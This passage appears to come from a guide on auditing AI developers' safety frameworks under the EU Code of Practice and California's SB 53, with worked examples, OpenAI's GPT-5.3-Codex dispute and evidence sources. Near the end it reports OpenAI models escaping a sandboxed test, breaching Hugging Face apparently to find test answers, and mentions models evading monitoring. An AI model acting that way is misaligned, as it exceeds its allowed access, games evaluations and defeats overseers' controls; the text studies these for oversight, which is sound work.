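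Some developers' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which typically let the company relax its safeguards if other companies' models already create a similar danger. Such a clause could make the tiers meaningless, because the company could treat a danger as acceptable once a rival had carelessly released a model that poses it. The Taskforce discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026, according to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office will accept them only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure. An examiner should check what would activate such a clause and what the company would have to prove. A developer cannot justify the clause by citing SB 53's exclusion for information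 available elsewhere, because that exclusion does not count information from other foundation models.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory will develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It may also have to restrict the model, keep it off the market or withdraw it.

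### A cyber tier in numbers

Suppose Brackwater signs the Code and replaces the engineer's afternoon with a proper test. It builds 50 simulated company networks and lets the model try to break into each one without human help. The score is the percentage of networks that the model takes over. Brackwater sets three tiers:

- Below 20 per cent, it releases the model with ordinary monitoring.
- From 20 to just under 60 per cent, it releases the model only if its filters stop at least 90 per cent of disguised hacking requests.
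- At 60 per cent or above, it gives access only to vetted security firms and keeps the weights on isolated servers.

The new model takes control of 21 of the 50 networks, a score of 42 per cent. That puts it in the middle tier and leaves a tier above it, as Measure 4.1 requires. The filters stop 96 per cent of disguised requests in testing. Brackwater deducts 4 percentage points for tricks that attackers have not yet found, which leaves 92 per cent, just above its minimum.

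The company also needs a margin on the hacking score. With earlier models, outside testers using better tools got scores up to 8 points higher than Brackwater's staff did, and a planned upgrade should add about 5 points. The adjusted score is 55 per cent, and Brackwater concludes that it can release the model to the public.

An examiner notices that 50 networks are a small sample. If they are a random selection from the networks the model might face, the usual 95 per cent margin of error on a score of 42 per cent is about 14 points either way. Brackwater left out this margin, and adding it to the score puts the model well into the top tier. The company then tests 500 networks. The model again takes control of 42 per cent of them, but the margin of error falls to about 4 points.

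| | 50 networks, sampling error ignored | 50 networks, sampling error included | 500 networks, sampling error included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Better tools | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Planned upgrade | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sampling error | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Adjusted score | 55 | 69 | 59 |
| Tier | Middle | Top | Middle |

The examiner's objection rests on Measure 4.1, which requires the margin to reflect uncertainty in the assessment. A small sample is an obvious source of that uncertainty. Brackwater answered with better evidence. Adding the errors together is also cautious, since they are unlikely to all reach their maximum at once. But another company could combine them differently, get a smaller margin and defend it.

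Six months later, further training raises the measured score to 49 per cent. With the same allowances, the adjusted score is 66 per cent, which puts the model in the top tier. Under Measure 4.2, Brackwater cannot release the model publicly on the basis of its filters. It can give the model to vetted security firms if it decides that the top tier's safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. Reaching a tier does not necessarily mean a ban, and the protection it provides depends on the safeguards the developer specified for that tier.

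Brackwater still chose the limit itself. It could not have released the original model to the public under a limit of 55 per cent, but could have released the improved one under a limit of 75 per cent. It also chose the simulated networks, and could have lowered every score by making them harder to attack. The Code sets no maximum acceptable probability of a major cyberattack, so an examiner cannot use one to work out the right limit.

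The duty to justify limits that freedom. Brackwater might argue that an attacker using a model below 60 per cent would still need an expert for the hardest steps. An examiner can ask whether the company tested this with real beginners, and whether its simulated networks resemble those of hospitals or power companies. If the framework's only reason for choosing 60 per cent is that it "seemed prudent", it contains no real justification and fails the content check. If Brackwater has run a serious study that other experts dispute, the examiner can record that a justification exists, but deciding whether it is good enough is an adequacy check.

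The Code gives that argument a firmer basis than SB 53 does. It requires "appropriate" tiers and mitigations, and its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The recitals call for interpreting every measure in light of the same objective. Disclosing how little it did would not help Brackwater, because the Code's purpose is to keep the risk acceptable. Signatories also promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, which adds a standard external to the framework itself.

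### The signatory's own assessment

Under Measure 1.3, the signatory must examine its framework at least every 12 months, counting from the date it puts a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or its own adherence to it. A near miss, the discovery of a way around an important safeguard, or a serious incident involving another company's similar model can be enough.

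The Framework assessment has two parts, which closely match the adequacy and adherence checks. On adequacy, the company assesses whether its processes and measures are appropriate for the risks from its models, given how it develops and uses them now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. On adherence, it identifies every time since the last assessment that it did not follow the framework, explains why, and sets out what it must do to comply in future. If it sees a risk of further breaches, it must plan how to prevent them.

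Larkfield followed its framework but relied on a weak exam. Under the Code, it would have to address that weakness, because once it had learned what the model could do, it could not honestly call the exam appropriate for the risk.

Measure 1.3 does not require an independent assessor, so the company can still judge itself, and a manager who approved a weak test has little reason to call it inadequate. The AI Office does not automatically receive the result either, because Measure 1.4 covers only the framework and its updates. For an outside auditor, the assessment is mainly a starting point. If it lists no breaches but the test logs show three missed deadlines, the auditor has found a problem with the company's internal checks as well as with its testing.

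### Assurance inside the company

Measure 8.1 addresses part of this problem by requiring the framework to allocate four responsibilities for managing systemic risk. The board or another independent body oversees risk management. Executives in charge of research or products are responsible for managing the risks that their work creates. Another executive supports and monitors the risk processes. Somebody else provides assurance to the board or independent body that those processes are adequate.

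A signatory can organise this in its own way, but it is presumed to comply if it adopts the arrangement described in Measure 8.1. Under that arrangement, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. The company assigns assurance to someone such as a head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit function or its equivalent. Small and medium-sized companies can use simpler arrangements.

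Brackwater's existing framework would not qualify for the presumption, because the same engineer tests the model and confirms that the company followed its procedures. The company could hire an internal auditor to check the engineer's work and report to a committee of the board. That would be an improvement because the auditor would have no reason to defend the original tests, although the auditor would still work for Brackwater.

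Different people also rely on this assurance than on an outside audit. Measure 8.1 directs it to the company's board or another suitable independent body, so an insurer or a member of the public might never see it. The text refers to the adequacy of the company's processes and does not mention adherence, though an internal auditor could hardly call a process adequate if staff were ignoring it. The Code requires external assurance only "as appropriate" and lists third-party auditors among those who may share the responsibilities "if available", so signatories have no general duty to hire one.

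It is not obvious how much of this a framework must spell out. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on Measure 8.1, because that measure most needs clarification, and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. It also includes a detailed checklist. An examiner should at least expect the framework to identify which role holds each responsibility and which body receives the assurance, so a statement such as "Safety is everyone's responsibility" would not be enough.

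### The Code and SB 53 compared

The Code gives an examiner more to check than SB 53 does, especially the developer's reasons for its limits. But fewer people can check a framework under the Code, because an outside auditor would need a signatory's permission to see the full document.

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic operate under both the EU Code and California's SB 53. If they use one document for both, the public can read most of the justifications they give the AI Office. A company could instead write a separate, shorter framework for California, because SB 53 does not require it to publish its reasons for choosing a threshold.

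| | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal position** | Voluntary way to show compliance with Article 55 | Statutory duty to publish a framework and comply with it |
| **Risks covered** | Four specified risks, including manipulation, plus others the signatory identifies | Catastrophic risks from three listed causes |
| **Thresholds** | Measurable tiers, at least one above the current model, applied with a safety margin | How the developer defines and assesses capability thresholds |
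| **Safeguards** | Outline of what each tier requires | How the developer applies mitigations |
| **Decision to proceed** | Only if the signatory determines that the risks are acceptable | How the developer reviews its assessments and mitigations when deciding |
| **Forecasts** | When a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | None |
| **Outsiders** | Whether and how their input affects decisions | How the developer uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations |
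| **Responsibilities** | Who holds oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance | How internal governance ensures that the developer follows its processes |
| **Security and incidents** | Part of the general description of mitigations | Two separate topics |
| **Outside standards** | No separate item, but the framework must be state of the art | How the developer incorporates national, international and industry standards |
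| **Duty to justify** | Trigger points, acceptance criteria and forecasts | Only material changes to the framework |
| **Who sees the full text** | The AI Office, without redactions; the public gets a summary only where necessary to assess or mitigate risk | The public, apart from redactions |

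## Turning a framework's wording into testable criteria

An adherence check needs criteria that an auditor can test against the developer's records. To write them, the auditor must first establish which document the developer has to follow, because Anthropic and OpenAI each have a safety policy and a separate document written for regulators. The auditor must then work out what each sentence of that document commits the developer to do.

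### Which document is the criterion

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published on 19 December 2025, was the first plan for complying with SB 53 from a major developer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic describes its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that may go beyond the law's requirements or differ from them. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would not breach SB 53's duty to comply with the framework. In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that the law stops developers from quietly abandoning their commitments, but this is true only of commitments in the compliance document.

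OpenAI made a similar split on 28 May 2026. It kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks and published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The new document is the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its fuller framework under the EU Code.

The two OpenAI documents define dangerous capabilities in nearly the same words. For cyberattacks, Tier 2 in the Frontier Governance Framework closely follows the "High" level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Tier 3 follows the "Critical" level. The documents differ in what happens when a model reaches those levels.

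| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability, or Tier 2 | Security controls, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | "Appropriate" mitigations for the model and its deployment |
| Critical cyber capability, or Tier 3 | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
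| A rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, but only under published conditions | No such clause |
| Harmful manipulation | Outside the framework | Covered, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |

The split therefore puts some of OpenAI's most specific promises outside the duty to comply, although the SB 53 document is stricter than the voluntary one in that it omits the clause about rivals. The Attorney General could argue that a duty to halt is still implied, since OpenAI writes that it may approve a model for continued development where the remaining risk is acceptable. But that sentence doesn't clearly forbid development where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

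The difference soon mattered in practice. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra might meet the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An auditor could ask whether the pause met the promise to halt further development. But that promise is in the voluntary policy, so an audit limited to the SB 53 framework would not cover it.

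A cross-reference can bring part of a voluntary policy into the audit criteria. OpenAI's SB 53 framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who approves deployments, so an auditor could reasonably include that appendix. Including the whole policy would be harder to justify, because OpenAI presents it as covering practices that go beyond what the law requires.

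A company may have a good reason to keep a voluntary policy separate from its legally required framework, since it can try out stricter rules in the policy without risking a penalty if one proves unworkable. The auditor needs to find out which rules are in which document. An auditor of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI should likewise ask which document the company has designated as its SB 53 framework, rather than assume it is the company's best-known safety policy. The developer should confirm in writing the framework's title, version and dates in force, and any other documents it incorporates.

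### From a sentence to a criterion

The auditor can then go through the framework sentence by sentence:

1. Copy out every commitment, and split any sentence that contains more than one. Descriptions in the present tense count too. Under SB 53's duty to comply, "we encrypt our weights" is a promise to keep encrypting them.
2. Record five things about each commitment: who must act, what triggers the duty, what they must do, by when, and what evidence would show whether they did it.
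3. Look for definitions of unclear terms in the rest of the framework, in documents it refers to, and in the law.
4. Grade the commitment as testable, testable with interpretation, or untestable.

A commitment is **testable** if two competent auditors with the same records would reach the same finding. It is **testable with interpretation** if they would reach the same finding only after agreeing on what a term means. It is **untestable** if no record could show a breach, either because the wording permits every outcome or because it relies on a judgement with no standard to assess it against.

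These grades apply ISAE 3000's reliability requirement to individual sentences. They do not measure how much protection a commitment provides, so Brackwater's afternoon of checking would get the top grade.

A clause that sets no deadline has a more serious gap than one that names no responsible team. The developer is responsible for carrying out a clause even if no team is named, but if there is no deadline, a developer that hasn't acted can say that it still intends to.

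The auditor should agree with the developer on what the framework's wording means before looking at the evidence. Once both sides know what is in the logs, the developer has a reason to prefer the meaning that produces a pass, and an auditor who wants to be hired again may be tempted to accept it. If they can't agree, the auditor can report the finding under each meaning and explain which fits the text better.

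### Four clauses from OpenAI's framework

The following clauses come from OpenAI's SB 53 framework.

| Clause | Trigger | Action and deadline | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OpenAI will complete a Framework Assessment at least once every 12 months" | Time since SB 53 and the Code took effect | Assess the framework within 12 months | A dated assessment | Testable for California |
| "Model weights are protected through encryption (at rest and in transit)" | OpenAI holds unreleased weights | Encrypt them at all times | System settings, key records, inspection of storage | Testable |
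| "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" | Remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Add sufficient mitigations before deployment | Risk decision, written justification, launch approval | Testable with interpretation |
| "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains" | None | None | None could show a breach | Untestable |

The assessment clause is simple to check for California, where the first 12 months run from 1 January 2026. The starting date is less clear under the Code, because OpenAI could count from the Code's publication in July 2025 or from August, when the AI Act's duties for these models began to apply. An auditor would need to agree on a starting date with OpenAI. A dated assessment would show only that OpenAI had carried one out, not that it was thorough.

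The encryption clause is fairly clear, but OpenAI also promises access controls and gives multi-factor authentication only as an example. If staff could open the weights with a password alone, OpenAI could reply that it had not guaranteed multi-factor authentication. The auditor should therefore grade the promise to encrypt and the promise to control access separately.

The deployment clause could be read as applying when OpenAI judges the remaining risk too high, or when the risk actually is too high. The auditor can test the first reading, because OpenAI also promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable. If the record shows that managers judged the risk unacceptable and launched the model unchanged the next day, OpenAI broke the clause. An adequacy check would cover whether OpenAI was right to judge a risk acceptable.

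OpenAI would comply with the clause about expert input whether or not it consulted any outside experts. The clause helps cover SB 53's topic on third parties in a content check, but an adherence check can't test it. The older Preparedness Framework goes slightly further. It commits OpenAI to working with independent evaluators if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". An auditor could at least ask for a record of that decision and the reasons for it.

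### How an undefined baseline reverses a finding

A clause can contain a precise number and still be ambiguous. Suppose Larkfield promises a full evaluation whenever a model's training compute reaches four times that of the last fully evaluated model. That model took 1×10^26 operations to train, so the duty applies from 4×10^26. Releasing a model trained with 5×10^26 operations without a full evaluation would break the promise, but releasing one trained with 3×10^26 would not.

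Suppose instead that Larkfield had promised a full evaluation "whenever training compute increases fourfold", without specifying the starting point. Larkfield measures from the intermediate model, which gives an increase of 5×10^26 / 3×10^26, or 1.67 times. On that basis, no evaluation is required, and the auditor records a pass instead of a breach even though the model and the records are the same as before.

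If Larkfield trebles its training compute with every new model, the gap grows:

| Model | Training compute | Multiple of previous model | Multiple of last fully evaluated model | Evaluation if measured from last fully evaluated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1×10^26 | – | – | Already done |
| B | 3×10^26 | 3 | 3 | No |
| C | 9×10^26 | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| D | 27×10^26 | 3 | 3 | No |
| E | 81×10^26 | 3 | 9 | Yes |

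If Larkfield measures increases in compute from the previous model, it never has to run another full evaluation, even though model E used 81 times as much compute as model A. If it measures from the last fully evaluated model instead, it must fully evaluate any model that used at least four times as much compute as that one.

An auditor could support that interpretation by arguing that the clause exists to catch growth in capability, including growth spread over several models. Larkfield might reply that it had consistently measured from the previous model at earlier launches. That practice would be some evidence of what the company meant, but customers who had read only the framework could not have known about it.

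Even the more precise clause has other gaps. It leaves "full evaluation" undefined, so Larkfield could spend a morning testing the 3×10^26 model, call that a full evaluation, and not owe another until 12×10^26. It also leaves unclear whether reinforcement learning counts toward the compute total. A model that uses 3.6×10^26 operations in its original training and 0.6×10^26 in reinforcement learning passes 4×10^26 only if both count. SB 53 counts both in its definition of a frontier model. That gives the auditor a reason to do the same, though the statute's definition does not automatically apply to Larkfield's own terms. Finally, the clause sets no deadline, so Larkfield could release the model and evaluate it later.

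A better clause would read: "If a model's total training compute, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, is at least four times that of the last model on which we ran every test in Appendix B, our evaluation team will run all of those tests on the new model before we release it or use it extensively in-house." The wording is clumsy, but two auditors could apply it and get the same answer.

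### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex involved a missing condition rather than a missing baseline. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law.

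OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026), a public account of the model's testing and safeguards, confirms the starting point of the allegation. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability. The company had no definitive proof that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a documentation page for software developers, links the model to version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025.

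For a model with High cyber capability, version 2 calls for safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against the model acting in harmful ways that nobody asked for. They apply once the model is in large-scale use inside OpenAI, which could begin weeks before a public launch. An auditor would therefore need to know when OpenAI's staff started using the model and how widely, as well as when customers got access.

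The dispute is about whether the clause has another condition. The next column of the same table describes the risks from High cyber capability, including that a model could get round the monitoring and isolation OpenAI uses to control it. OpenAI introduces that risk with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The safeguards column does not repeat those words.

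| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| **What triggers the safeguards** | High cyber capability and large-scale internal deployment | The same, plus long-range autonomy |
| **Evidence needed** | OpenAI's classification of the model and records of internal use | The same, plus evidence of how autonomous the model is |
| **Finding if internal use was large-scale** | OpenAI needed the safeguards | OpenAI needed them only if the model had long-range autonomy |

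The framework's text gives some support to OpenAI's reading. It describes the safeguards as specific to particular risks, and the only risk in the High cyber row that clearly involves a misaligned model is the one that mentions autonomy. A separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model also has a High capability in any of the main risk areas, which fits OpenAI's claim that it was concerned about the combination.

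The same entry can also support the Midas Project's position. If only highly autonomous models needed misalignment safeguards, the entry on autonomy would already cover most of what the cyber clause requires. The row for High biological and chemical capability does not require misalignment safeguards, which suggests that OpenAI added the requirement to the cyber row deliberately.

Another part of the framework supports the watchdog's reading. OpenAI lists a model's "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments it could make to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI would cite a lack of autonomy when assessing those safeguards, rather than as a reason to skip the assessment.

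Two outside readers took a similar view of the clause. In April 2025, the online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added "probably". After the launch, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said on X that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him, as Nolan reported. Two readings don't settle what the document means, but the April post is useful evidence because it came long before the dispute, when its author had no launch to defend or criticise.

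In the system card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it could suggest that any internal deployment at the High level needs the safeguards. OpenAI said it had noticed this only recently and would clarify its intended meaning in future versions. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the launch. That criticism is fair whatever OpenAI originally meant, because people who rely on a framework can only go by the published text. The Midas Project's reading of the clause is better, but OpenAI's is plausible enough that an auditor cannot ignore it.

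OpenAI's advisory group of senior staff also can't settle what the Preparedness Framework requires of a covered model. The framework gives the group the final decision when it is unclear whether a model is covered, which is a different question. And if a company could decide what a criterion means after launch, the criterion would provide little independent check.

#### What OpenAI's own reading leaves unproven

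Under OpenAI's reading, an auditor still has to find out whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated it in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI admits that it has no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well models complete command-line tasks.

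The other results in the system card are mixed. In simulated networks, the model succeeded in 80 per cent of attack scenarios, compared with about 53 per cent for its predecessor, which OpenAI interpreted as suggesting better long-horizon autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks. But the model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks.

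OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two capabilities differently. It classed the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. For autonomy, it had no robust test and relied on the absence of evidence that the model had the capability. The capabilities overlap, since one way to reach the High cyber level is to automate an attack from start to finish, although a human could still choose the target and direct the attack. If OpenAI couldn't rule out that degree of automation, an auditor should ask why it was more confident about autonomy.

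The evidence about the safeguards is less disputed. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but its system reviewed activity only after it had happened. The company acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal deployment, but believed the results suggested a low tendency towards misalignment.

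Based on what OpenAI has published, an auditor could report that the company probably did not follow the clause as the Midas Project reads it, if internal deployment was large-scale. The framework does not define "large-scale", so the auditor would need to agree on a meaning and check usage records. Under OpenAI's reading, the auditor could not confirm that the company followed the clause, because OpenAI has no threshold for deciding whether the model was autonomous enough to need the safeguards.

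#### The outcome so far

The legal question also depends on which document was OpenAI's SB 53 framework in February, more than three months before OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework. In the reply that Nolan reported, OpenAI defended its interpretation of the Preparedness Framework and did not argue that the law covered a different document. That suggests the Preparedness Framework was its SB 53 framework at the time, but an auditor would want written confirmation.

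The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No official ruling on the disputed wording is known. OpenAI's current SB 53 framework contains neither the disputed clause nor a clearer version of it, so an auditor checking a new model against it would find no promise of misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

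## Gathering evidence of what the developer did

An auditor who has agreed with Larkfield on what "full evaluation" means still has to find out whether Larkfield ran one. The best evidence is what staff recorded at the time, such as test logs, dated approvals and system settings. Neither SB 53 nor the Code makes those records public. Both instead require developers to report on their own conduct, and different readers receive different reports.

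| Evidence | The public | An outside researcher | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency report (California) | Yes, apart from redactions | Same as the public | Same as the public | Same as the public |
| Summaries of internal-use risk (California) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Critical safety incident reports (California) | At most, anonymised totals from 2027 | Same as the public | Yes | No |
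| Framework and Model Report (the Code) | A summary, only where necessary | Same as the public | Same as the public | Yes, in full |
| Serious incident reports (the Code) | No | No | No | Yes |
| The model | As released | Deeper access for some evaluators under the Code | As released | On request, under the AI Act |
| Test logs and approvals | No | Only if the developer agrees | Not through routine reports | On request, under the AI Act |

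### California's transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the moment it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. According to the statute's text in AGORA, a large frontier developer must also summarise:

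- the assessments of catastrophic risk it carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements for that model.

The last item comes closest to a public statement that the developer followed its framework. It carries some weight as evidence because SB 53 prohibits large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading claims about complying with their frameworks. The prohibition doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

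Developers don't have to publish a report on a model that only their own staff use, even if it is powerful and they use it for a year. The requirement applies when they "deploy" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Sharing a model mainly so that someone can develop or evaluate it doesn't count.

A developer may redact its framework or transparency report where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An auditor with access could later compare the two versions. But the retention rule covers only the redacted passages, not other records such as test logs. Leaving an embarrassing result out of a summary isn't redaction, so this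 rule doesn't require the developer to disclose the omission or keep the result, although a misleading omission could still be a violation.

### What an auditor can learn from a system card

Developers can meet these requirements in a system card. The card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which featured in the dispute over misalignment safeguards, contains a fair amount of information that an auditor can use.

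| Adherence question | What OpenAI states in the card | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI assign a cyber capability level? | Yes, High | The dated record of the decision |
| Did it test the model? | Yes, with mixed results in simulated attacks | Logs showing which version OpenAI tested, and any results it left out |
| Did outsiders take part? | Yes, including a US government centre and Irregular | Their full findings and the terms of their access |
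| Did it have misalignment safeguards for internal use? | It had monitoring that reviewed activity afterwards, which it admits would not be adequate for a formal report | When staff began using the model, and how widely |
| Did it establish whether the model had long-range autonomy? | It had no robust test and relied on proxies | A threshold to compare the results with |

OpenAI's admissions are the most useful evidence in the card. A company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own monitoring, so an auditor can rely on an admission of one more readily than on a claim that testing went well. For the other answers, the auditor can use the card to identify which records to request.

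An unreleased model may have no card. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune (2026) asked whether the models involved had reached the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework. The founder of the Midas Project thought they had on a plain reading, because they had chained together several previously unknown software flaws over a weekend without direction. OpenAI did not answer the question. In its disclosure, OpenAI promised to take its review to its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework. The two bodies' conclusions would be good evidence, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish them. An auditor using only OpenAI's SB 53 framework would have to ask about Tier 3 instead of the Critical level.

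### Reports on internal use

SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large frontier developers to confidentially send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and tell the Office about in writing.

The word "any" weakens the duty, because a developer that assesses nothing has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that tying a reporting duty to assessments without setting minimum requirements for them encourages companies to skip them or do them less rigorously. The framework can limit this problem by committing the developer to assessments. If Brackwater's framework promises an afternoon of checks before extensive internal use, skipping them breaks that promise even if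 no summary is due.

The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, as are incident reports and employees' disclosures to the state. Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may see them. The statute lets the state share incident reports and employee disclosures with the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but it does not list internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict this kind of sharing, because assessments of unreleased models may contain the information most relevant to national security.

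Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of how a model got round its monitoring could help someone repeat it. But secrecy prevents anyone outside the state from comparing the summary with the developer's public claims. An auditor whom the developer lets in should ask for copies of the summaries and compare them with the full assessments. If staff had recorded that a model disabled its monitoring twice but the summary mentioned only one occasion, the auditor would have found a problem without having to judge how dangerous the model was.

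### The EU Model Report

Signatories to the Code must give the AI Office a more detailed document, the Model Report, normally by the time they place the model on the market. They can take up to 15 more business days if they immediately provide an interim report and the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith. The Code, whose text Zacherl reproduces, allows redactions in the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires them.

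The signatory must give its reasons for proceeding, including a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the safety margins it used and how it made the decision. It must also describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In the earlier cyber example, Brackwater would have to explain why it adjusted a measured score of 42 per cent to 59 and why it set the limit at 60. It would also have to acknowledge that further training could easily push the model over that limit. The AI Office could then check whether Brackwater revisited its decision when it did that training.

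The Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and describe how the signatory ran and scored the tests. This makes it harder to report only the flattering results. For each relevant evaluation, the signatory must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. A sample might show the task Brackwater gave the model, the commands the model tried and the network's responses. A reader might discover from it that the model failed because the simulated network had crashed, which a table of scores would not reveal.

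Five random samples will probably catch a common fault but may miss a rarer one. If the network crashed in half of Brackwater's 500 tests, the chance that at least one of the five samples would include a crash is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. If it crashed in a tenth of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent would take 29 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples and may need to. Because the signatory draws the random samples itself, the AI Office should also ask how it did so.

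The Code also normally requires signatories to use independent external evaluators before release, and the Model Report must include the evaluators' available reports. If a signatory used none, it must explain how it met one of the Code's exceptions. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. These evaluators could rerun a test like Brackwater's to see whether they also get 42 per cent, but they could not check whether the right executive approved the release, because their access does not extend to the company's minutes.

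The public sees much less, because Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only where necessary. The signatory may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It also initially decides what is necessary, so a Model Report could contain excellent evidence of adherence and have no public version.

### Employees as a source of evidence

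An employee may know that a test described in the system card never took place. California protects some employees who disclose such things, but SB 53's own protections apply only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

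The narrow definition matters less when a developer has broken its framework, because that violates SB 53, and the act preserves every employee's rights under California's general whistleblower law to report violations. The definition matters more when a developer follows a weak framework. Suppose Larkfield has followed its framework, but a product engineer notices that the new model can coach a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure. There may be no violation to report. A member of the risk team with reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger to the public could rely on SB 53's protection, but the product engineer probably could not.

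SB 53 protects a covered employee's disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not mention independent auditors or journalists. A developer that hires an auditor should therefore promise in writing that staff may speak freely to the auditor, or the interviews may reveal little. The Code applies to more people, since it describes a healthy risk culture as one where developers do not retaliate against any worker who provides well-founded information about systemic risks.

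Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and share disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. Records of these reports and updates can help an auditor establish when management learned of a problem. A lack of reports is weak evidence by itself that there were no problems, because staff may be afraid to use the channel. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

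### Testing the incident rules on the Hugging Face breach

An incident report can reveal a failed safeguard that no system card mentions, but only if the event meets the legal definition of an incident. The Hugging Face breach was the first serious test of both regimes. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against cyberattacks to measure how well its models could hack. The models escaped the isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July.

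#### California's definition

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The breach clearly fell outside three of the four types of critical safety incident.

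| Type of critical safety incident | The Hugging Face breach |
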